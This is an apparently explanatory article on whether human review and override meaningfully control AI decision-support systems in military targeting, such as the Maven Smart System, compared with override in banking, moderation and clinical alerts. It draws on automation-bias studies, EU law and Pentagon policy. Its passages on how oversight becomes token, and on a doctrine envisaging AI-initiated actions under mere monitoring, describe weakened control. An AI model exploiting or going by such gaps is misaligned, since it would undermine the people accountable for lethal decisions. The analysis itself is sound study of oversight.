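# Human review and override of AI decision support in military targeting

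## AI decision support in targeting and the points where a human can intervene

Military targeting is the process of deciding what or whom to attack, with which weapon and when, and then checking the result. Here, an AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or assesses things for a human who formally decides. It might pick out vehicles in drone video, link a phone to a suspected fighter, propose a target, or compare the aircraft that could reach it. It does not fire weapons itself. The United States uses such software on a large scale, chiefly the Maven Smart System. Israel has used several systems in Gaza, and Ukraine uses others against Russian forces.

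Governments and manufacturers usually respond to concerns about these systems by saying that a commander reviews the output and can override it. Override here means any human act that rejects, corrects, suspends or reverses what a system proposes or does. How well review and override address those concerns depends on where in the process a person can intervene, and on what that person can see and do at that point.

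### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that some classifications include landmines. Decision support is also older than present-day AI, since programmers were writing rule-based "expert systems" decades ago. Machine learning and large language models (the models behind chatbots) can now combine far more data, of more kinds. A decision-support system may describe, by filtering and flagging information; predict, for example, where enemy troops will move; or prescribe, by recommending a course of action or nominating a target for approval. One product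 can do any or all of these.

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents the attack. The same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human accepts it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore think that efforts to reduce the risks of decision support must focus on whether users can "challenge, correct or disregard" inaccurate outputs.

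A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the human does nothing, perhaps because of overload or a lost connection, the attack goes ahead only in the second case. The American Patriot air-defence missile can work either way. In manual mode, the operator has to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Because the hardware is the same in both modes, whether a given system counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon can depend on its settings and on the orders its crew has received.

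Diplomacy has concentrated on autonomous weapons. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty even on these weapons, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Maven falls outside the definition the delegates were arguing over, because a human decides whether to attack.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone video with AI. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests by its employees, and the data-analytics company Palantir became the main contractor. The project grew into a platform called the Maven Smart System, which the Joint Staff, the regional combatant commands, parts of the intelligence community and NATO allies use. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the system would become a "program of record",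 meaning that it is formally approved and has its own place in the budget.

The fullest public description of the Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on public Pentagon demonstrations, statements by named officials, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS has reviewed. Manson reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in satellite or drone video, and human analysts validate the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these detections and compares the aircraft or other weapons nearby by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options.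 The user then orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface.

The step from detection to target drew the most attention. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it at a Palantir event in March 2026. *Killen mit KI*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, recounts him saying that a left click, a right click and another left click turn a detection into a target. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing and includes no error rates.

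Maven also contains a language model. Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024 to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and CSIS states that Anthropic's models went on to power Maven's language functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes scenarios from Palantir's own demonstrations, not recorded wartime use. In them, an analyst asks a chatbot what enemy unit might be present, and it replies that it could be an armoured battalion. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures, then ask for options, including an airstrike, to forward to a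 commander.

The evidence of AI use in the war itself comes from anonymous sources. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas, reports that Claude and similar tools sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders, according to multiple sources familiar with US operations against Iran who spoke to CNN. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC's sources said that imagery organised in Maven went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials reportedly also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command, but this comes from someone to whom Palantir had demonstrated the system, which is weaker evidence than testimony from someone who wrote or received such briefs. No named official confirms these uses in either report.

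Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 5 October 2026 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreements to supply models on classified networks. CSIS, writing before the changeover, could not say which of these companies' models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

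### One target through the cycle

The targeting cycle runs from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving a target, to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it up differently, and in practice the steps overlap and loop back. In a hypothetical case, a command wants to stop rocket fire from a rural district, and a drone passes over a farm where a long truck is parked beside a shed.

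The targeting cycle starts before the drone takes off, when commanders set the objective and decide what kinds of objects count towards it, in this case rocket launchers and the vehicles that supply them. Blanchard and Bruun consider meaningful AI support for this phase more an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly. Commanders can override at this point through general orders that remove a category from the list or forbid attacks in an area. These orders bind everyone further down the chain of command.

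The sensor data come next. The analyst sees the drone's video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals together on one map. The system has not yet proposed anything to reject, but the analyst can distrust a feed or send the drone round again. The age of an image matters a good deal. Outdated photographs are a suspected cause of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as Watson notes, though nobody has shown that AI had a part in it.

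A computer-vision model draws a box round a truck and labels it a rocket launcher. The analyst sees the box and the video together and can accept, delete or correct the label. This is probably the easiest override in the targeting cycle, because the label and the evidence for it are on the same screen. But it only works for things the model has flagged, so if no model has detected a family sheltering in a shed, there is no box to correct. Boxes also affect where people look. Banner and Backbone summarises an account in The Intercept of a 2019 strike at Barisha, in Syria. According to that account, Maven picked out a vehicle before the strike that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground then ordered the attack.

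Fusion joins the detection to other intelligence records. The software may associate the truck with a telephone that was near earlier launch sites, or the shed with a database entry that lists it as a weapons store. When the target is a person, the link can be statistical. A system may indicate someone as a potential target because data on his daily habits correlate with those of other suspects. The analyst now sees a conclusion drawn from several sources. To correct it, the analyst has to go back to the original record and find out who entered it, when, and on what grounds, which takes longer than looking at a picture. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such technology his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Automation saves most of the gathering time, but it may also remove an unintended check,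 since an analyst who gathered the records by hand had at least handled each of them.

Nomination turns the observation of the truck into a proposal to attack it. In Maven, as Stanley demonstrated, this takes a few clicks, after which the target enters a workflow for others to consider. If software ranks the queue, it also affects which nominations get a careful look. A person can decline to nominate the truck, send the entry back for more evidence, or move it down the list. At the detection step the analyst asked whether the object was a launcher, but the question now is whether it is a lawful target, which a correct label does not settle. For example, a vision model may correctly label a burnt-out launcher that no longer has any military use. Proposing to attack it would be a wrong nomination, meaning the nomination of a person or object that is not a lawful target.

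The legal and collateral-damage checks apply three basic rules of the law of war:

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct their attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack when the incidental civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
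- **Precautions in attack:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

Software can help by mapping the critical infrastructure around the farm, estimating the damage, or suggesting a munition. The commander's staff and legal adviser see an estimate of who and what is near the shed. They can reject the target, choose a smaller weapon, wait until the farm workers have gone home, or ask for another hour of surveillance. Whether the expected deaths are excessive is a value judgement that even a perfect estimate of their number cannot settle. Experts cited by Lyngaas say armed forces should never leave that judgement to a machine.

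At the approval stage, the file reaches a commander with the authority to order the strike. The commander may have very little to read, if the account of one-page briefs is right. In principle, the commander has every form of override available and can refuse, postpone, approve with conditions, or demand the underlying video. Officials who speak of a human in the loop generally mean this approval. It follows several earlier judgements (the label, the link to the records, the nomination, the damage estimate) that the commander did not make and may not be able to inspect.

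Humans can still stop a strike after it has been approved. While the aircraft is on its way, software can track the truck and report if it moves. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. The crew watches live video and can suspend or abort the attack if children walk into the yard. The crew has little time to do this, because it can steer only some guided weapons away after release.

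Finally, software can compare images from before and after a strike to estimate what the strike destroyed. An analyst can correct that estimate, stop a second strike based on it, or record that the target was wrong so that the same database entry does not lead to another wrong nomination.

### The right to override and the capacity to use it

A person formally has the right to say no at each of these steps, and vendors and officials mostly talk about that right. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report published in The News. Frank Whitworth, while director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Both statements could be true even if the reviewer approved everything within seconds.

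Whitworth's remark appears in Nadibaidze's essay *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, which argues that the presence of a human does not guarantee human judgement. People need to be able to understand a system, reasonably foresee its effects in the situation at hand, and act on their own decision. The person reviewing the truck therefore needs enough time to watch the video and to wait for an answer if she sends the nomination back. She also needs the image itself, its date, and the record behind the claim about the shed, because extra time does little to help if her only photograph is out of date.

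The reviewer also needs competence, which includes knowing what the system tends to get wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for the Danish defence authorities, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) recommend that commanders receive enough information about how a system was trained and tested and what risks it carries. They also warn that the volume of data can overwhelm human oversight, so more information does not always help. The reviewer must also be free to reject a nomination. Nadibaidze points to accounts of Israeli forces using AI in ways that prioritised the quantity of targets. In a unit that measures its performance by output, a reviewer still has the right to reject a nomination but may face consequences for doing so.

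"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the standard that human involvement must actually shape the use of force, not merely be present. Governments and lawyers disagree about what would satisfy it.

Reviewers can also err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting the output when following it would have been better. The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer rejects, and the false veto rate is the share of correct nominations rejected. Suppose that 100 nominations arrive and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones has a catch rate of 60 percent and a false veto rate of 10 percent, and approves 85 targets, of which 4 are wrong. The catch rate means little without the false veto rate, because a reviewer who rejects all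 100 nominations has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every lawful strike.

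## How override works in commercial systems

A bank that screens card payments can make the same two kinds of error as a person who reviews target nominations. It can let a fraud through or block an honest purchase. There are too many payments for people to check each one, so software scores every payment for the probability of fraud and decides most cases without human review. Typically, it approves payments with low scores, declines those with very high scores, and refers the rest to a person. Sometimes a bank analyst reviews the payment, but often the bank texts the cardholder, who is the better reviewer because she knows whether she made the purchase.

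In confidence-threshold routing, software acts alone when its confidence passes a set threshold, people decide the doubtful cases, and appeals, refunds or a rollback (restoring the earlier state) deal with the errors that remain. Online platforms moderate content in much the same way. Software removes posts it scores as near-certain violations, moderators review a queue of less certain ones, and users can appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a removal, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone.

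Clinical alerts are closer to decision support in targeting, because the software never acts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy or a drug interaction, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. A doctor who clicks through out of habit overrides the software, whereas someone with the same habit in a targeting workflow would be approving what the software proposes.

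### The threshold rule

Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that acting is right, B the benefit of acting rightly and H the harm of acting wrongly, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)H. Doing nothing has a value of zero. Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

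p > H / (H + B)

Suppose that wrongly blocking a purchase costs a bank 5 and stopping a fraud saves it 100. The bank should then block any purchase whose probability of fraud is above 5/105, or about 4.8 percent, even though a purchase just above that threshold is very probably honest. At the threshold, the bank blocks 20 honest purchases for each fraud it stops and breaks even, because 20 times 5 is 100.

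*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule for software classifiers, dividing the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the two error costs, and cites the computer scientist Charles Elkan for the explanation. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Multiplying top and bottom by H gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples from ordinary practice: doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

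The threshold can also differ from one case to the next. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) models a bank that pays a fixed cost to investigate any payment it stops, fraudulent or not, and loses the full amount of any fraud it misses. If an investigation costs €10, the threshold is 1 percent for a €1,000 payment and 50 percent for a €20 payment. Letting through a €1,000 payment with a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent carries an expected loss of €100, so spending €10 to stop it is worthwhile.

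For some decisions, acting wrongly does more harm than failing to act. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumes that deleting a good edit is worse than missing a bad one, and tests ratios between the two harms from 1 to 50. When a wrong deletion was counted as more than 30 times as harmful as a missed bad edit, the best threshold on the data was 1, so the model was useless for telling good edits from bad.

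| Decision | H | B | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a card purchase | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Stop a €1,000 payment | €10 | €990 | 1% |
| Stop a €20 payment | €10 | €10 | 50% |
| Delete a Wikipedia edit, at a cost ratio of 30 | 30 | 1 | 96.8% |

All of this assumes that p is a real probability. Höppner and colleagues point out that a score that only ranks payments from least to most suspicious is not enough. Suppose a model scores a group of payments at 10 percent, but only 2 percent of them are fraudulent. A bank with a 4.8 percent threshold will block them all and lose money by doing so.

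The rule so far offers two choices, allowing a payment or blocking it. Routing adds a third, paying a person to review it. With the card figures above, if a review costs 2 and the reviewer never errs, review is the best choice for payments with a 2 to 60 percent chance of fraud. The bank should allow payments below that range, and the software should block those above it without review. If the reviewer instead stops only 80 percent of frauds and wrongly blocks 10 percent of honest purchases, the range shrinks to between about 3 and 10 percent. Above 10 percent, the software should block every payment, because the reviewer would release too many frauds. The value of sending doubtful decisions to people therefore depends heavily on how well they review them, which researchers have measured mostly in hospitals.

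### What clinicians do with alerts

Clinicians override most of the drug interaction warnings they receive. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90 percent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8 percent in a larger review that had not yet passed peer review. These rates don't show whether the clinicians are careless or the alerts are poor. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, which is too wide to determine which explanation is right.

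*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of them, and in most cases they were probably right to. Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the others concerned related drugs. In about half of all cases, the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was recorded, which suggests that the patient tolerated it.

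But clinicians also overrode 98.5 percent of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, almost the same share as for the rest. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason from the menu to dismiss it. If clinicians override about 99 percent of alerts regardless of content, they will override about 99 percent of the wrong ones without using any judgement.

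People do not treat every alert this way. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37 percent) about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. The rate ranged from 4 percent in emergency medicine to 57 percent in rheumatology. An override does not always mean disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors who overrode a blood-pressure alert for kidney patients most often said they would repeat the measurement. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, so alerts seem to do some good despite the overrides.

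### Clinicians given wrong advice

When software offers a diagnosis rather than a warning, clinicians tend to accept it too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. The drop could even be larger with a very low error rate, because readers would have less reason to stay alert.

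Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 73.3 percent in this group and 84.9 percent in the group with unaltered advice. If the averages cover all six cases, the gap was larger on the three cases with planted errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

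*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

A follow-up trial tried to reduce this problem with on-screen cues. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the cues (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the ratings should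 fail whenever the models share a mistake.

Reviewers can also lose the benefit of a system by ignoring its good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

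### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). For decisions among fixed options, the kind an approver makes, the second figure was −0.27.

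The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are evidence about override in particular.

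*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, which makes the finding less firm. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. The agents included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused this.

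Explanations have a mixed record, though designers often propose them as the remedy for blind trust. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of a biased answer, but its estimates are very imprecise.

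Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of human review. A bank pays analysts to review payments so that they catch particular costly errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches the most expensive errors, but the experiments show that a bank cannot assume its reviewers will do so.

### What European law requires of human review

Two European laws require human review of some civilian decisions. One of them, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan does. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or that have the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent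 must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the software decides. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, such token review does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract, even though the lender formally makes that decision.

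Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets design requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

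Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. If two reviewers make independent mistakes and each catches 60 percent of wrong matches, together they catch 84 percent. If each also rejects 10 percent of correct matches, together they reject 19 percent. But when both work from the same blurred photograph, their mistakes are not independent, and the second check adds much less.

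The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 can therefore cover an image-matching product when the police use it but not when the military does. Article 14 is not yet binding even for civilian users. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already fall under EU safety law. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

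Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that rules of this kind can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, for reasons the experiments above support. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame for its errors onto front-line employees. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He would also give the public a say in the decision.

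Article 14 is open to this criticism, since it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its defenders could reply that it asks for more than a signature. Its list resembles the four requirements that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work: an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over her own state (such as not being exhausted), and the motivation to do the job properly. The paper's workshops show how easily overseers can lose that motivation. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

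### The conditions that make commercial override work

Confidence-threshold routing works well for card payments partly because errors can be undone, which keeps H small. A bank can block 20 honest people for each thief only because a customer whose card fails can answer a text message and pay a minute later. Where errors cannot be undone quickly, the same threshold can do serious damage, and a death in a hospital or a strike cannot be undone at all. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that made it very hard to prescribe an antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. Four patients who needed treatment immediately got it late.

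The bank also learns how its decisions turned out when cardholders dispute charges they did not make. It can use these disputes to check whether payments scored at 10 percent are fraudulent one time in ten. Some outcomes stay hidden, because a customer whose card is declined may use another one and never tell the bank. Hospitals usually know less. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues looked at patient outcomes. A hospital that does check can correct its system. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that found 92 percent of its alerts were clinically insignificant. It replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75 percent fewer alerts.

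Much of the information about errors comes from people who complain. A cardholder whose payment is blocked and the author of a deleted post both learn of the decision, know facts that the software lacked, and have a way to object. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Complaints also lead to corrections that internal reviewers would be unlikely to make, since a reviewer who missed an error has no particular reason to look again.

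Finally, someone has to put H and B on the same scale. A bank can use money, although its figure of 5 for a blocked purchase may leave out most of the harm to a traveller stranded at a petrol station. Höppner and colleagues allow for a variable cost that reflects the trouble caused to the cardholder. In medicine, patients can make the comparison themselves, because both the benefit and the harm fall on them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as a blood clot should want twice the probability of disease before taking a blood thinner.

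## The view that the commander's decision is sufficient control

In targeting, a commander has to weigh harm against benefit. On one view, this is all the control that decision-support software needs. Software may find, rank and propose targets, so long as an accountable commander decides whether to attack. The US Department of Defense holds this view most openly, though several allied militaries take a similar position and many military lawyers defend it. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summarized it for the Senate Armed Services Committee around the end of April 2026, saying "We follow the law and humans make decisions" and adding that "AI is not making lethal decisions."

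A Pentagon official told CNN that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Defenders of this position can accept that commanders sometimes err and still argue that an AI-assisted strike is under the same control as any other strike, because someone who can refuse it and will answer for it must approve it first.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

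The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy in this area. The directive, first issued in 2012, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its central rule is that both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

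Under this rule, the armed services must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not.

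The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters. As of March 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

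Campaigners would prefer a standard of meaningful human control. The US government avoids that phrase partly because it distinguishes judgement from control. A pilot who fires a homing missile can't steer it afterwards, but she has already judged that the target, the weapon and the moment are right. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. It gave much the same reason for leaving the standard vague in a 2016 statement at the United Nations, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A person may not have time to approve each shot when a ship is defending itself against incoming missiles, but does have time in a planned raid on a building, so any single rule would be too strict for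 the ship or too loose for the raid.

The directive sets no minimum for human review. There is good reason not to set one minimum for every case, but the Pentagon could set different minimums for different cases. *Just Security* notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. Ten seconds of review and a full day could therefore both count as "appropriate".

The Pentagon official who spoke to CNN also said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive itself requires less than that, since it sets out how to get approval for autonomous weapons.

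### How far the rules reach decision-support software

The directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It covers a guided bomb, but apparently not the Maven software that found the bomb's target. The directive therefore applies to decision support indirectly, because the person who authorises the bomb's use must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war regardless of how the target was nominated.

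CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply the directive to the drone or munition and should extend it to the software that selects targets. But its proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so Maven would still fall outside it as long as a person approved each strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further and make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about AI-generated target lists. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

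The AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, apply more directly to decision support because they cover the department's AI capabilities in general. They require personnel to remain responsible for how they use AI and to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a standard that again depends on what counts as appropriate.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued as a memo in January 2026, aims to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). On 9 January, Hegseth also ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order fits the view that the law and the chain of command should set the limits, rather than the supplier.

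In April, the military revised its joint targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The doctrine leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. But a new chapter on the future also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", rather than humans initiating them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be true, since the chapter is about the future. But the argument that a commander's decision is sufficient control would not apply to a system that the commander only monitors.

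The directive may also be changing. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, or by about 3 September. In a letter that month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 version into law. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the 2023 text by early December 2026, though officials could have revised it quietly, as they did the targeting doctrine.

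### Staff work and software as filters

Commanders have always based decisions on information that other people have filtered. A general does not watch every drone video or read every intercept. Analysts select and summarise what matters, and few people would say that the general loses control as a result. Defenders of this view see no reason why that should change when software does part of the analysts' work.

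Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes a similar comparison in Lyngaas's article, saying that AI, like people, is only as good as its data. Investigators of a mistaken strike would therefore ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. Corn is nonetheless critical of the Pentagon's current approach, which he compares to sprinting with scissors.

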